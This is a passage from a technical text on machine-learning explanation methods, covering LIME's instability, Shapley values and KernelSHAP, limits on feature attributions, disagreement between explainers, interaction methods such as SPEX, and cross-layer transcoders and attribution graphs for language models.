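The kernel width can hide a feature as well. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg used a slightly different version of LIME that weights variations by their actual distance from the input. Their model computed 10 times one feature minus 10 times another and didn't use the other eight features. With a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, though the model gives both features equally large weights. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient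 vanished. The standard version doesn't have this flaw for linear models, because the width drops out of its formula. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, though, they found a coefficient that changed sign as they varied the width, so the same feature would appear to raise the output at one width and lower it at another.

Similar formulas exist for other kinds of input. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limits for texts and finds that they make sense for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, if the model's output changes smoothly, a segment's coefficient resembles the total of its integrated gradients, which add up the model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the real one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives the limits for a small text classifier with one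 attention layer. These limits closely matched five runs of LIME with default settings. They differed a good deal from explanations based on the model's gradients at the input, so two explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction even when both work as designed.

### Repeated runs that disagree

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that LIME's explanations of image predictions are sensitive to the randomness of its samples, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as fairly robust to it. They explained the same prediction twice with 16,384 variations each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. This index is the number of features that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists of ten features with five in common score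 5/15, or 0.33.

The weights cause this. The default width for images is 0.25, so each missing segment multiplies a variation's weight by exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. If an image has 20 segments, a typical variation lacks ten of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one variation in 50,000 lacks at most one segment, so a run of 16,384 usually contains none. With almost no weight on the data, the ridge penalty dominates and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

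This probably also explains a puzzling claim in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that all coefficients approach zero as the width shrinks to zero. In the loan example, which has no penalty, the coefficients approach 0.8 and 0.4 instead.

Tan, Tian and Li's first fix builds the weights into the sampling. For the loan applicant with q = 0.25, the program would change each input with a probability of 0.2 and count all variations equally. The coefficients would still converge on 0.72 and 0.32, but far fewer samples would be wasted. The researchers prove that, when there is a penalty, this version converges exponentially faster than LIME. The user still has to choose a sensible width. At the default width for images, the probability of removing any given segment would be about one in nine million, so nearly every sample would be the original image.

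*Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, 2026) reviews several other methods that deal with the randomness directly. S-LIME keeps adding samples until the explanation passes a statistical test for stability, which takes more computation. DLIME replaces the random samples with training data. It groups the data into clusters and uses the cases from the cluster nearest to the input, which makes explanations much more consistent but sometimes less accurate near the input. BayLIME uses prior knowledge about the coefficients.

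However, consistency across runs is weak evidence that an explanation is right. In the example with five bins, repeated runs would all give a coefficient near zero for a feature that the model multiplies by 10.

### Variations unlike any real input

LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered inputs, many of which could never occur. For tables, the standard software draws each feature separately, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, the samples don't reflect even strong correlations in the training data. TREPAN's artificial inputs had the same problem. It may be worse for LIME, because a person who asks about one real prediction gets an explanation based partly on the model's outputs for impossible inputs.

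It is not clear what "removing" a segment of an image means. LIME usually fills the segment with its average colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tried this on a photograph that a model classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. When they filled all the segments but one with their average colours, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%. Average colours leave many outlines visible, so the model could still recognise the dog, and an explanation based on them would understate how much the segments matter. Black hides more, but it also adds a colour that the model may associate with certain classes. Removing words from a text is easier because most text models accept inputs of any length, so a program can delete a word without replacing it.

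Painting over segments also moves the image far from the original. Tan, Tian and Li treated each image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as a vector of pixel values. They found that the distance between the original and LIME's variations was about 0.7 times the length of the original vector. Giving distant variations low weights cannot correct for this if there are no close ones. For the image in their example, the surrogate's R² was close to zero.

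Their second repair is to add small random changes to the input, which needs no replacement colour and keeps every sample close to the original. But the coefficients then describe how the output responds to slight alterations, whereas many people looking at an image explanation want to know what would happen if an object were missing. Another approach is to make the variations more realistic. According to the review by Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, ALIME does this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress real data and rebuild it, and CA-LIME uses known causal relations between features.

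All these repairs assume an honest model, but a developer can deliberately build one that misleads explainers such as LIME.

### Surrogates that can bend

Even with better samples, a linear formula can't fit a model that curves or has interactions close to the input. Shrestha and colleagues therefore developed HF-LIME, which draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a more flexible surrogate, a formula made of hinge functions. A hinge function is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so a sum of several can approximate a curve. The formula can also contain products of hinge functions, which represent interactions.

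The researchers tested HF-LIME on five datasets with three types of black-box model and six kernel widths. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, which samples from the same kind of ball but fits a linear formula. For a random forest trained on credit data, at LIME's default width, the typical error in imitating the predicted probability was 0.320 for LIME, 0.145 for LEMON and 0.090 for HF-LIME. Across all tests, HF-LIME's error averaged 64.8% below LIME's and 32% below LEMON's. HF-LIME had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 88 of the 90 combinations.

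Shrestha and colleagues measured errors on samples from the ball, which resemble the training samples of LEMON and HF-LIME but not those of LIME. Part of LIME's larger error therefore comes from testing it on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. LEMON and HF-LIME differ mainly in the type of surrogate, so the 32% reduction in error relative to LEMON is a fairer estimate of what the bends and interactions contribute than the comparison with LIME.

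Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced LIME's linear formula with decision trees or random forests to explain four classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. They ran each explanation 30 times with 5,000 variations and compared the top ten features. The linear surrogate's R² fell as low as 0.047 for XGBoost, a type of tree ensemble, whereas single trees reached about 1 for all four classifiers with several ways of generating the variations.

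These results warrant some caution because the experiment covered only three network connections, and an R² near 1 is convincing only on samples held back from the fitting. As with global surrogates, high fidelity did not guarantee stability. When the random changes followed a bell curve, single trees imitated another decision tree almost perfectly, yet the average Jaccard index of their top ten features was only 0.71. With other random changes, the index reached 0.99 for one of the classifiers.

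A more flexible surrogate is also harder to interpret. For the loan model, adding the product income × postcode to the formula would remove the dependence on q. But 0.4 of the applicant's score would then come from income and postcode jointly, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it between them. The usual bar chart, with one bar per feature, can't show this joint term. A random forest is even harder to interpret, as Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene concede.

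### Choosing among the variants

Knab and colleagues sort the variants by the step they change (the parts, the samples, the fit or the presentation) and by which of five problems they address: samples that miss the model's behaviour near the input, a surrogate that imitates the model badly, explanations that are hard to read, unstable results and long running times. Solving one problem can worsen another. For instance, more samples usually make results more stable but increase the running time, because each sample requires another query to the black box. The survey treats poor samples and poor imitation as separate problems because a linear surrogate can imitate the model badly even with perfect samples.

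In *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency*, Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) divide local surrogates into modules for the interpretable representation, the sampling and the explanation. They advise analysts to choose and test each module for the task instead of picking a finished tool. With tables, for example, a decision tree can set bin boundaries where the model's output changes, while the usual rule of putting an equal share of the data in each bin can set them regardless of the output. Analysts can also choose how to weight the variations. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME but weights the variations differently.

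An analyst can also rerun an explanation with different widths, bins, replacement colours and random seeds, and report only what stays the same. For the loan applicant with high income, the coefficient for postcode lies between 0.2 and 0.4 at every width and is always smaller than the one for income. The analyst can therefore tell this applicant that postcode 1 raised the score and that income mattered more, but should state the width alongside any exact figure for postcode.

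## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

The loan model gives the applicant with high income, postcode 1 and no debt a score of 0.9. Income and postcode together contribute 0.4 of this, and LIME divides that amount differently at each kernel width. Shapley values use a fixed rule to divide it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s for sharing a group's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's outputs for this input and for a reference input.

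### The average over all orders

Suppose the reference applicant has 0 for all three inputs and so scores 0.1. The analyst starts there, switches one feature at a time to the real applicant's value, and records how much each switch changes the score. Switching income first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, and switching postcode next raises it to 0.9, so each adds 0.4. If postcode is switched first, it adds nothing and income then adds 0.8. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, here 0.6 for income and 0.2 for postcode. Debt gets 0 because both applicants have none. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

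Many orders involve the same steps, so the usual formula adds up sets of features instead:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs through every set of features that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the size of that set. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent, which here means set to the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Postcode adds 0.4 whenever S contains income. The weights of those sets are 1/6 for income alone and 1/3 for income and debt, which add up to 1/2, so postcode gets half of 0.4, or 0.2.

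Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its usual name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They considered all explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers, added to the output for the reference, equal the prediction. LIME can violate this. With q = 0.25, its formula gives the applicant 0.88 instead of 0.9.
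- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are, the feature's number doesn't fall.

For a given definition of an absent feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. The properties don't determine that definition, so someone has to choose it.

### KernelSHAP

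An exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features. That takes eight queries for three features and more than a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression gives the same values, which makes them the coefficients of a surrogate model like LIME's. Their method, KernelSHAP, has no penalty for complexity and weights a variation with k of the n features present by

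weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly for the reference and for the input being explained. With ten features, a variation with one or nine of them present has a weight of 0.1, and a variation with five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the input, whereas these are symmetric, so variations close to the reference count as much as variations close to the input. KernelSHAP is therefore local only in the sense that it explains one prediction.

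To see the regression at work, take a reference applicant with low income, postcode 0 and a debt, who scores 0.0. All three features now differ from the real applicant's, so the variations cover all eight kinds of applicant. The six between the two ends each have a weight of 1/3, and the best formula that matches both ends is

score ≈ 0.6 × income + 0.2 × postcode + 0.1 × (1 − debt)

It is exact for four kinds of applicant and 0.2 too high for the other four, which gives an R² of 0.82 over all eight. The best linear formula is off by 0.1 for everyone and has an R² of 0.91. Matching exactly at the two ends therefore means larger errors for the four kinds of applicant it overestimates.

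With many features, KernelSHAP queries the model on only a sample of the variations. Lundberg and Lee report that fitting all the Shapley values together reaches similar accuracy with fewer queries than estimating each one separately.

### What the applicant is compared with

Debt got 0 against the first reference and 0.1 against the second, although the model and the applicant stayed the same. The table adds a third reference (the average over all eight kinds of applicant) and two simpler calculations that change one feature at a time.

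| Calculation | Income | Postcode | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, reference all zeros (score 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley, reference with debt (score 0.0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shapley, average of all eight (score 0.35) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Setting one of the applicant's features to 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Giving the all-zero reference one of the applicant's features | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

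All the rows are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.4 in the fourth row is how much the prediction would fall if the applicant moved to another district. That row doesn't divide up the 0.8, because it includes the joint 0.4 twice, once under income and once under postcode. The last row leaves it out entirely. Shapley values assign half of the joint 0.4 to each feature. This treats the two equally, but it is a convention, because the loan formula doesn't assign the joint amount to either feature.

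The second row explains why this applicant did better than an indebted one with low income. The third row is closer to common practice, because SHAP usually takes its reference from the training data. For a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value is then the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. A feature with an average value therefore gets zero even if its coefficient is large. LIME's bins can produce the same misleading zero.

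### Absent features that others give away

When the reference is a whole population, "absent" can mean two things. Lundberg and Lee define it as "unknown", so v(S) is the model's average output over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. That average is hard to estimate, so KernelSHAP usually assumes that the features are independent and fills in the absent ones from the whole population. The two calculations differ when features are correlated.

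Suppose half the people in the lender's records have high income and live in postcode 1, and the other half have low income and live in postcode 0. Half of each group has debt, and the average score is 0.45. Income and postcode each reveal the other, so under the first definition, knowing either one raises the expected score to 0.85, and each gets 0.2. If the analyst assumes independence, income gets 0.3 and postcode 0.1. Debt gets 0.05 either way.

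The first definition can also credit features that the model never uses. If everyone with high income had a premium bank card and nobody else did, the card would reveal the income, and income, postcode and card would get 0.13 each. The independent version gives the card no credit, but it runs the model on people with high income in postcode 0, who don't exist in the records. The independent version suits someone who wants to know which inputs the formula uses, while the first suits someone who wants to know what each fact about the applicant reveals about the score.

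### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Many people also use Shapley values to judge questions such as whether the score would rise if the applicant earned a little more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the values may be no better than guessing for this purpose. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

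The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that part of the reference lies outside the small range of values that the question concerns. It also assumes that the model comes from a flexible family. However the model behaves within that range, the family must include a model that behaves the same way there and continues in straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

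Two models with income as their only feature show why the result holds. Income runs from 0 to 10, and the applicant's income is 5 and the reference's is 0. Model A rises in a straight line from 0.3 at income 0 to 0.7 at income 10. Model B rises from 0.3 at income 0 to 0.6 at income 4, then falls by 0.1 for each further unit. Both give the applicant 0.5 and the reference 0.3, so any complete method attributes 0.2 to income in both. But earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, because changing a model's outputs far from the input can give the attribution any desired value without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

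They state the conclusion in terms of a test that looks only at the attributions and decides between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a falling model, and specificity is the chance that it correctly passes a rising one, each taken for the worst model of its kind. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no test based on the attributions can guarantee more than a coin can.

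To check whether their worst-case result applied only to rare models, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a random number a. For certain references, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope at the input for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They then trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections. To find the right answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

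The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, the usual methods all recover its behaviour, and for a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives the right answer. Otherwise, the user can query the model directly, as the researchers did to obtain their right answers. To check whether changing one feature within some range moves the output by more than a chosen amount, a user can try random values from that range. If at least a tenth of the range would reveal the effect, 22 random tries have a 90% chance of finding it. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change at once, reaching about 20,000 for ten features in the researchers' example.

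The result doesn't apply to the loan model either, because its inputs are only 0 or 1 and can't change slightly, but the same mistake is still possible there. Debt got 0 against the first reference although it lowers every applicant's score, so a zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

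### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the numbers directly, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

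The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Four of them look at the k most important features in each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that both lists contain.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user selects.

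For the loan applicant, LIME with q = 0.25 gives income 0.72, postcode 0.32 and debt −0.1. The Shapley values computed against the reference with debt are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With k = 3, feature and rank agreement are both 1, but the two measures that include the sign are 2/3. The two results for debt don't contradict each other, because LIME's −0.1 is the effect of having a debt and the Shapley value of 0.1 is this applicant's gain from having none.

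This difference between slopes and contributions probably explains much of what Krishna and colleagues found when they compared six methods on two tables of data. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each method in the second. For example, a feature with a value of −1 and a slope of 10 gets 10 from a method that reports slopes and −10 from one that multiplies slopes by values.

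Other disagreements are harder to dismiss. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news texts, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

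Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 researchers and engineers. In 68% of the answers, the participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They said they would rely on KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Krishna and colleagues classed 86% of the answers about how to resolve disagreements as either arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing how.

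*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree without either answering the user's question. For example, every complete method would report 0.2 for income in the case of models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues instead advise users to define the task first, which at least rules out methods that answer a different question.

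### Interactions in long texts

Another response is to stop giving every feature a separate number. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate numbers can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes crediting groups instead. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", the praise depends on "never" and "fails" together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that don't account for interactions gave each of these words a positive score.

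Scoring every combination quickly becomes impossible. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five words, and earlier methods for interactions could handle only about 20 features. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations usually have much effect. It replaces some words with a placeholder, records the model's output, and fits a surrogate of the form

output ≈ Σ F(T) × (+1 or −1)

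Each T is a set of words. Its sign is +1 if an even number of its words are missing and −1 if an odd number are. Each F(T) is called a Fourier coefficient.

The loan applicant is again a small example, with the all-zero reference and debt left out. The score is 0.9 with both features, 0.5 without postcode, and 0.1 without income, whether or not postcode is present. The coefficients are 0.4 for the empty set, which is the average score, 0.3 for income, 0.1 for postcode, and 0.1 for the pair. When both features are present, all four signs are positive, so the coefficients add up to the score of 0.9. Doubling the coefficients for the single features gives their Shapley values, 0.6 for income and 0.2 for postcode. In models with more features, larger sets with an odd number of features also contribute to the Shapley values, but pairs never do. The surrogate therefore contains enough information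 to calculate the Shapley values, as well as information that they leave out.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying every set. It chooses its masks, the patterns of missing words, so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred groups and the outputs give only each group's total. Since most coefficients are close to zero, many groups contain just one large one. SPEX then repeats the queries with shifted masks, which flip a coefficient's sign or leave it unchanged depending on the words in its set. It decodes the resulting sequence of signs to identify those words, much as a receiver uses an error-correcting code to repair a garbled message. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it has found, which may leave another large one alone in its group, and continues until it finds no more.

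Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random masks per text. They call this faithfulness, but it is fidelity because it compares only outputs. SPEX beat methods without interactions by up to 20% on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. For one set of questions, people had already marked the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX's strongest interactions matched these sentences better than the strongest interactions from other interaction methods did.

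The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the people on the track. Asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the largest share of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the well-known version of the puzzle.

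The main drawback is the number of queries, about 20,000 for an input with 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced it about tenfold by using a second pattern. When a set of words has a strong joint effect, the smaller sets within it usually matter too. When they dropped one word from each of the strongest interactions they examined, on average more than 80% of the remaining sets were also among the strongest. Decision trees find such nested patterns easily because each question in a tree builds on the previous ones.

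ProxySPEX masks words at random and trains boosted trees to predict the language model's output from which words were masked. Boosted trees are a series of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. In two tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity. The coefficients approximate the trees, which approximate the language model, so they can't be a better guide to the language model than the trees are. The trees did poorly in simulations where large sets of inputs affected the output but their subsets didn't.

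Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than a lasso-fitted linear formula's. With more queries, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear formula had stopped. Removing the words that ProxySPEX ranked highest changed the output over 20% more than removing the lasso's top-ranked words.

Butler and colleagues note that SHAP had done far worse in the earlier SPEX tests, with an R² below zero. This can happen, for example, if a model outputs 1 when all ten of its input words are present and 0 otherwise. Each word then has a Shapley value of 0.1, so with half the words missing, the values predict 0.5, but the model outputs 0. Over all possible masks, R² is about −280, although the ten values correctly divide the original prediction. Random masks remove about half the words, while the Shapley weights are largest for versions of the input with nearly all or nearly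 none of them.

Both teams concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores.

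## Simplified stand-ins for language models

No short formula or small decision tree can imitate everything a language model does, so researchers use two other kinds of surrogate. Some replace parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret and keep the rest. Others study an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, in place of a closed one.

### Replacing neurons with features

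Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the text, and each layer adds to these vectors. Attention layers move information from one position to another. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately, using neurons. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what a given neuron does. One proposed reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them.

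A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. Researchers train it to turn the layer's input x into the layer's output y through a much larger number of units, only a few of which are active at once:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Researchers call these units features, although they are parts of the network and not inputs such as income. W_enc holds each feature's input weights, and JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero, which gives the vector a of feature activations. Each feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the output. For example, a feature with activation 2 and decoder vector (0.5, −1) adds (1, −2). People usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

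Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the vector at one layer but can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole series with one feature. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

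The first sum runs over the layers and measures the error in reproducing their outputs. The second sum, the sparsity penalty, runs over the features and grows as more of them become active. Here a is a feature's activation, and ‖d‖ is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. tanh levels off at 1, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

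### The replacement model and its error terms

A replacement model is a copy of the network that uses the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLP layers' outputs and keeps the attention layers the same. Small errors add up because each layer receives vectors that earlier substitutions have already changed.

The largest replacement for the research model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. Because the replacement often predicts a different token, they don't use it directly to explain a prediction.

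Instead, researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. As Barez and colleagues describe, they run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers by which it rescales its vectors, and keep these fixed in the replacement model. At every layer, they also add an error term, which is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's. If the real output is (3, 1) and the transcoder gives (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). With these changes, all the replacement model's activations and outputs match the original's on that prompt.

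This match is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error terms would produce it for any transcoder, however bad. The loan model's linear surrogate shows the same problem. For the applicant with high income, postcode 1 and no debt, the surrogate gives 0.8 and the model gives 0.9. A stored correction of 0.1 makes the surrogate exact for this applicant, but a surrogate that gives everyone 0 would be just as exact with a correction of 0.9. If the applicant had the other postcode, the corrected linear surrogate would no longer be exact. It would give 0.7, while the model would give 0.5.

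Ameisen and colleagues therefore alter the same internal values in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare how the two respond. They call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An arrow from node s to node t has the value

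activation of s × weight from s to t

Because the attention patterns and rescaling numbers are fixed, the values on the arrows into a feature add up to its input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. Its input is 4, half of which comes from the "Texas" feature.

To find a node's total influence, the researchers convert the arrows into shares of each node's input, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path. If "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to the "Austin" feature, and "Austin" supplies 80% of the input to the output token, "Texas" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The error term has an influence of 10%. The total influence over all paths is A + A² + A³ + …, where A is the table of shares, A² covers paths of two arrows, A³ covers paths of three, and so on.

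The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, which typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graph often still has hundreds of nodes. They then group related features by hand, because the automatic methods they tried, including clustering, did not produce all the groups they needed.

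Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there, together with "capital", to "Austin", as well as a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the first path, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because the researchers changed the original model and observed its output.

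For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had one set of paths for the approximate size of the result and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The two sets of paths therefore seem to be separate, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one of them fails.

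### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the cases they describe are successes, and that even these graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas result therefore shows that such a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

Many failures involve attention. The graphs show what information attention moves, but not why the model moved it from one position rather than another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again, models predict "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but omits the key fact that the model attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from three options as the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how it recognised the right answer.

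Error terms can also hide the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software in a prompt written in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its cause.

The researchers measure this problem with two scores, though neither measures faithfulness. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features or tokens. For a prompt about a patent office, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for two small open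 models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

Tests on the original model are more informative, though some are easier to pass than they look. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, suppressing a feature almost always has the predicted effect on the features it directly feeds. Checking whether the predicted effects also appear further along the path is a stricter test. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's influence values and the actual effects on later features.

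They also made the same changes in the local replacement and the original. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Agreement became much worse over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about the combined effect of a long chain of them.

### A penalty that rewards shortcuts

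A cross-layer transcoder can imitate every layer accurately and still leave out steps in the original model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but the separate transcoders also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other in turn. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

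Critics have tested for the problem in a network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it outputs "true" if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer checks each pair, and the second layer checks whether both pairs differ. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly, like the lookup version of the loan program.

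Training can produce this shortcut because of the sparsity penalty. When both pairs differ, a faithful transcoder needs three active features, one for each pair and one for the final answer. If each has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, the total of ‖d‖ × a is 3. A single feature that detects the whole combination can write the same three results with an activation of 1 and the decoder vector (1, 1, 1), for a total of √3, or about 1.73. The shortcut therefore has a lower penalty and adds no reconstruction error.

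If someone erases the first layer's signal that a and b differ, the original network outputs "false", but the shortcut still outputs "true" because it never uses that signal. Separate transcoders for each layer can't take this shortcut, since only second-layer features can produce the second layer's output.

Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that a transcoder would stay close to the original model's mechanisms if it was trained on a broad range of text and imitated every layer instead of only the final output. Neither precaution helped in the small network, because the training data contained every possible input and the shortcut matched both layers. Another proposed remedy is to add up the decoder lengths of each layer separately in the penalty. Here, that raises the shortcut's penalty only to √2 + 1, or 2.41, which is still less than 3.

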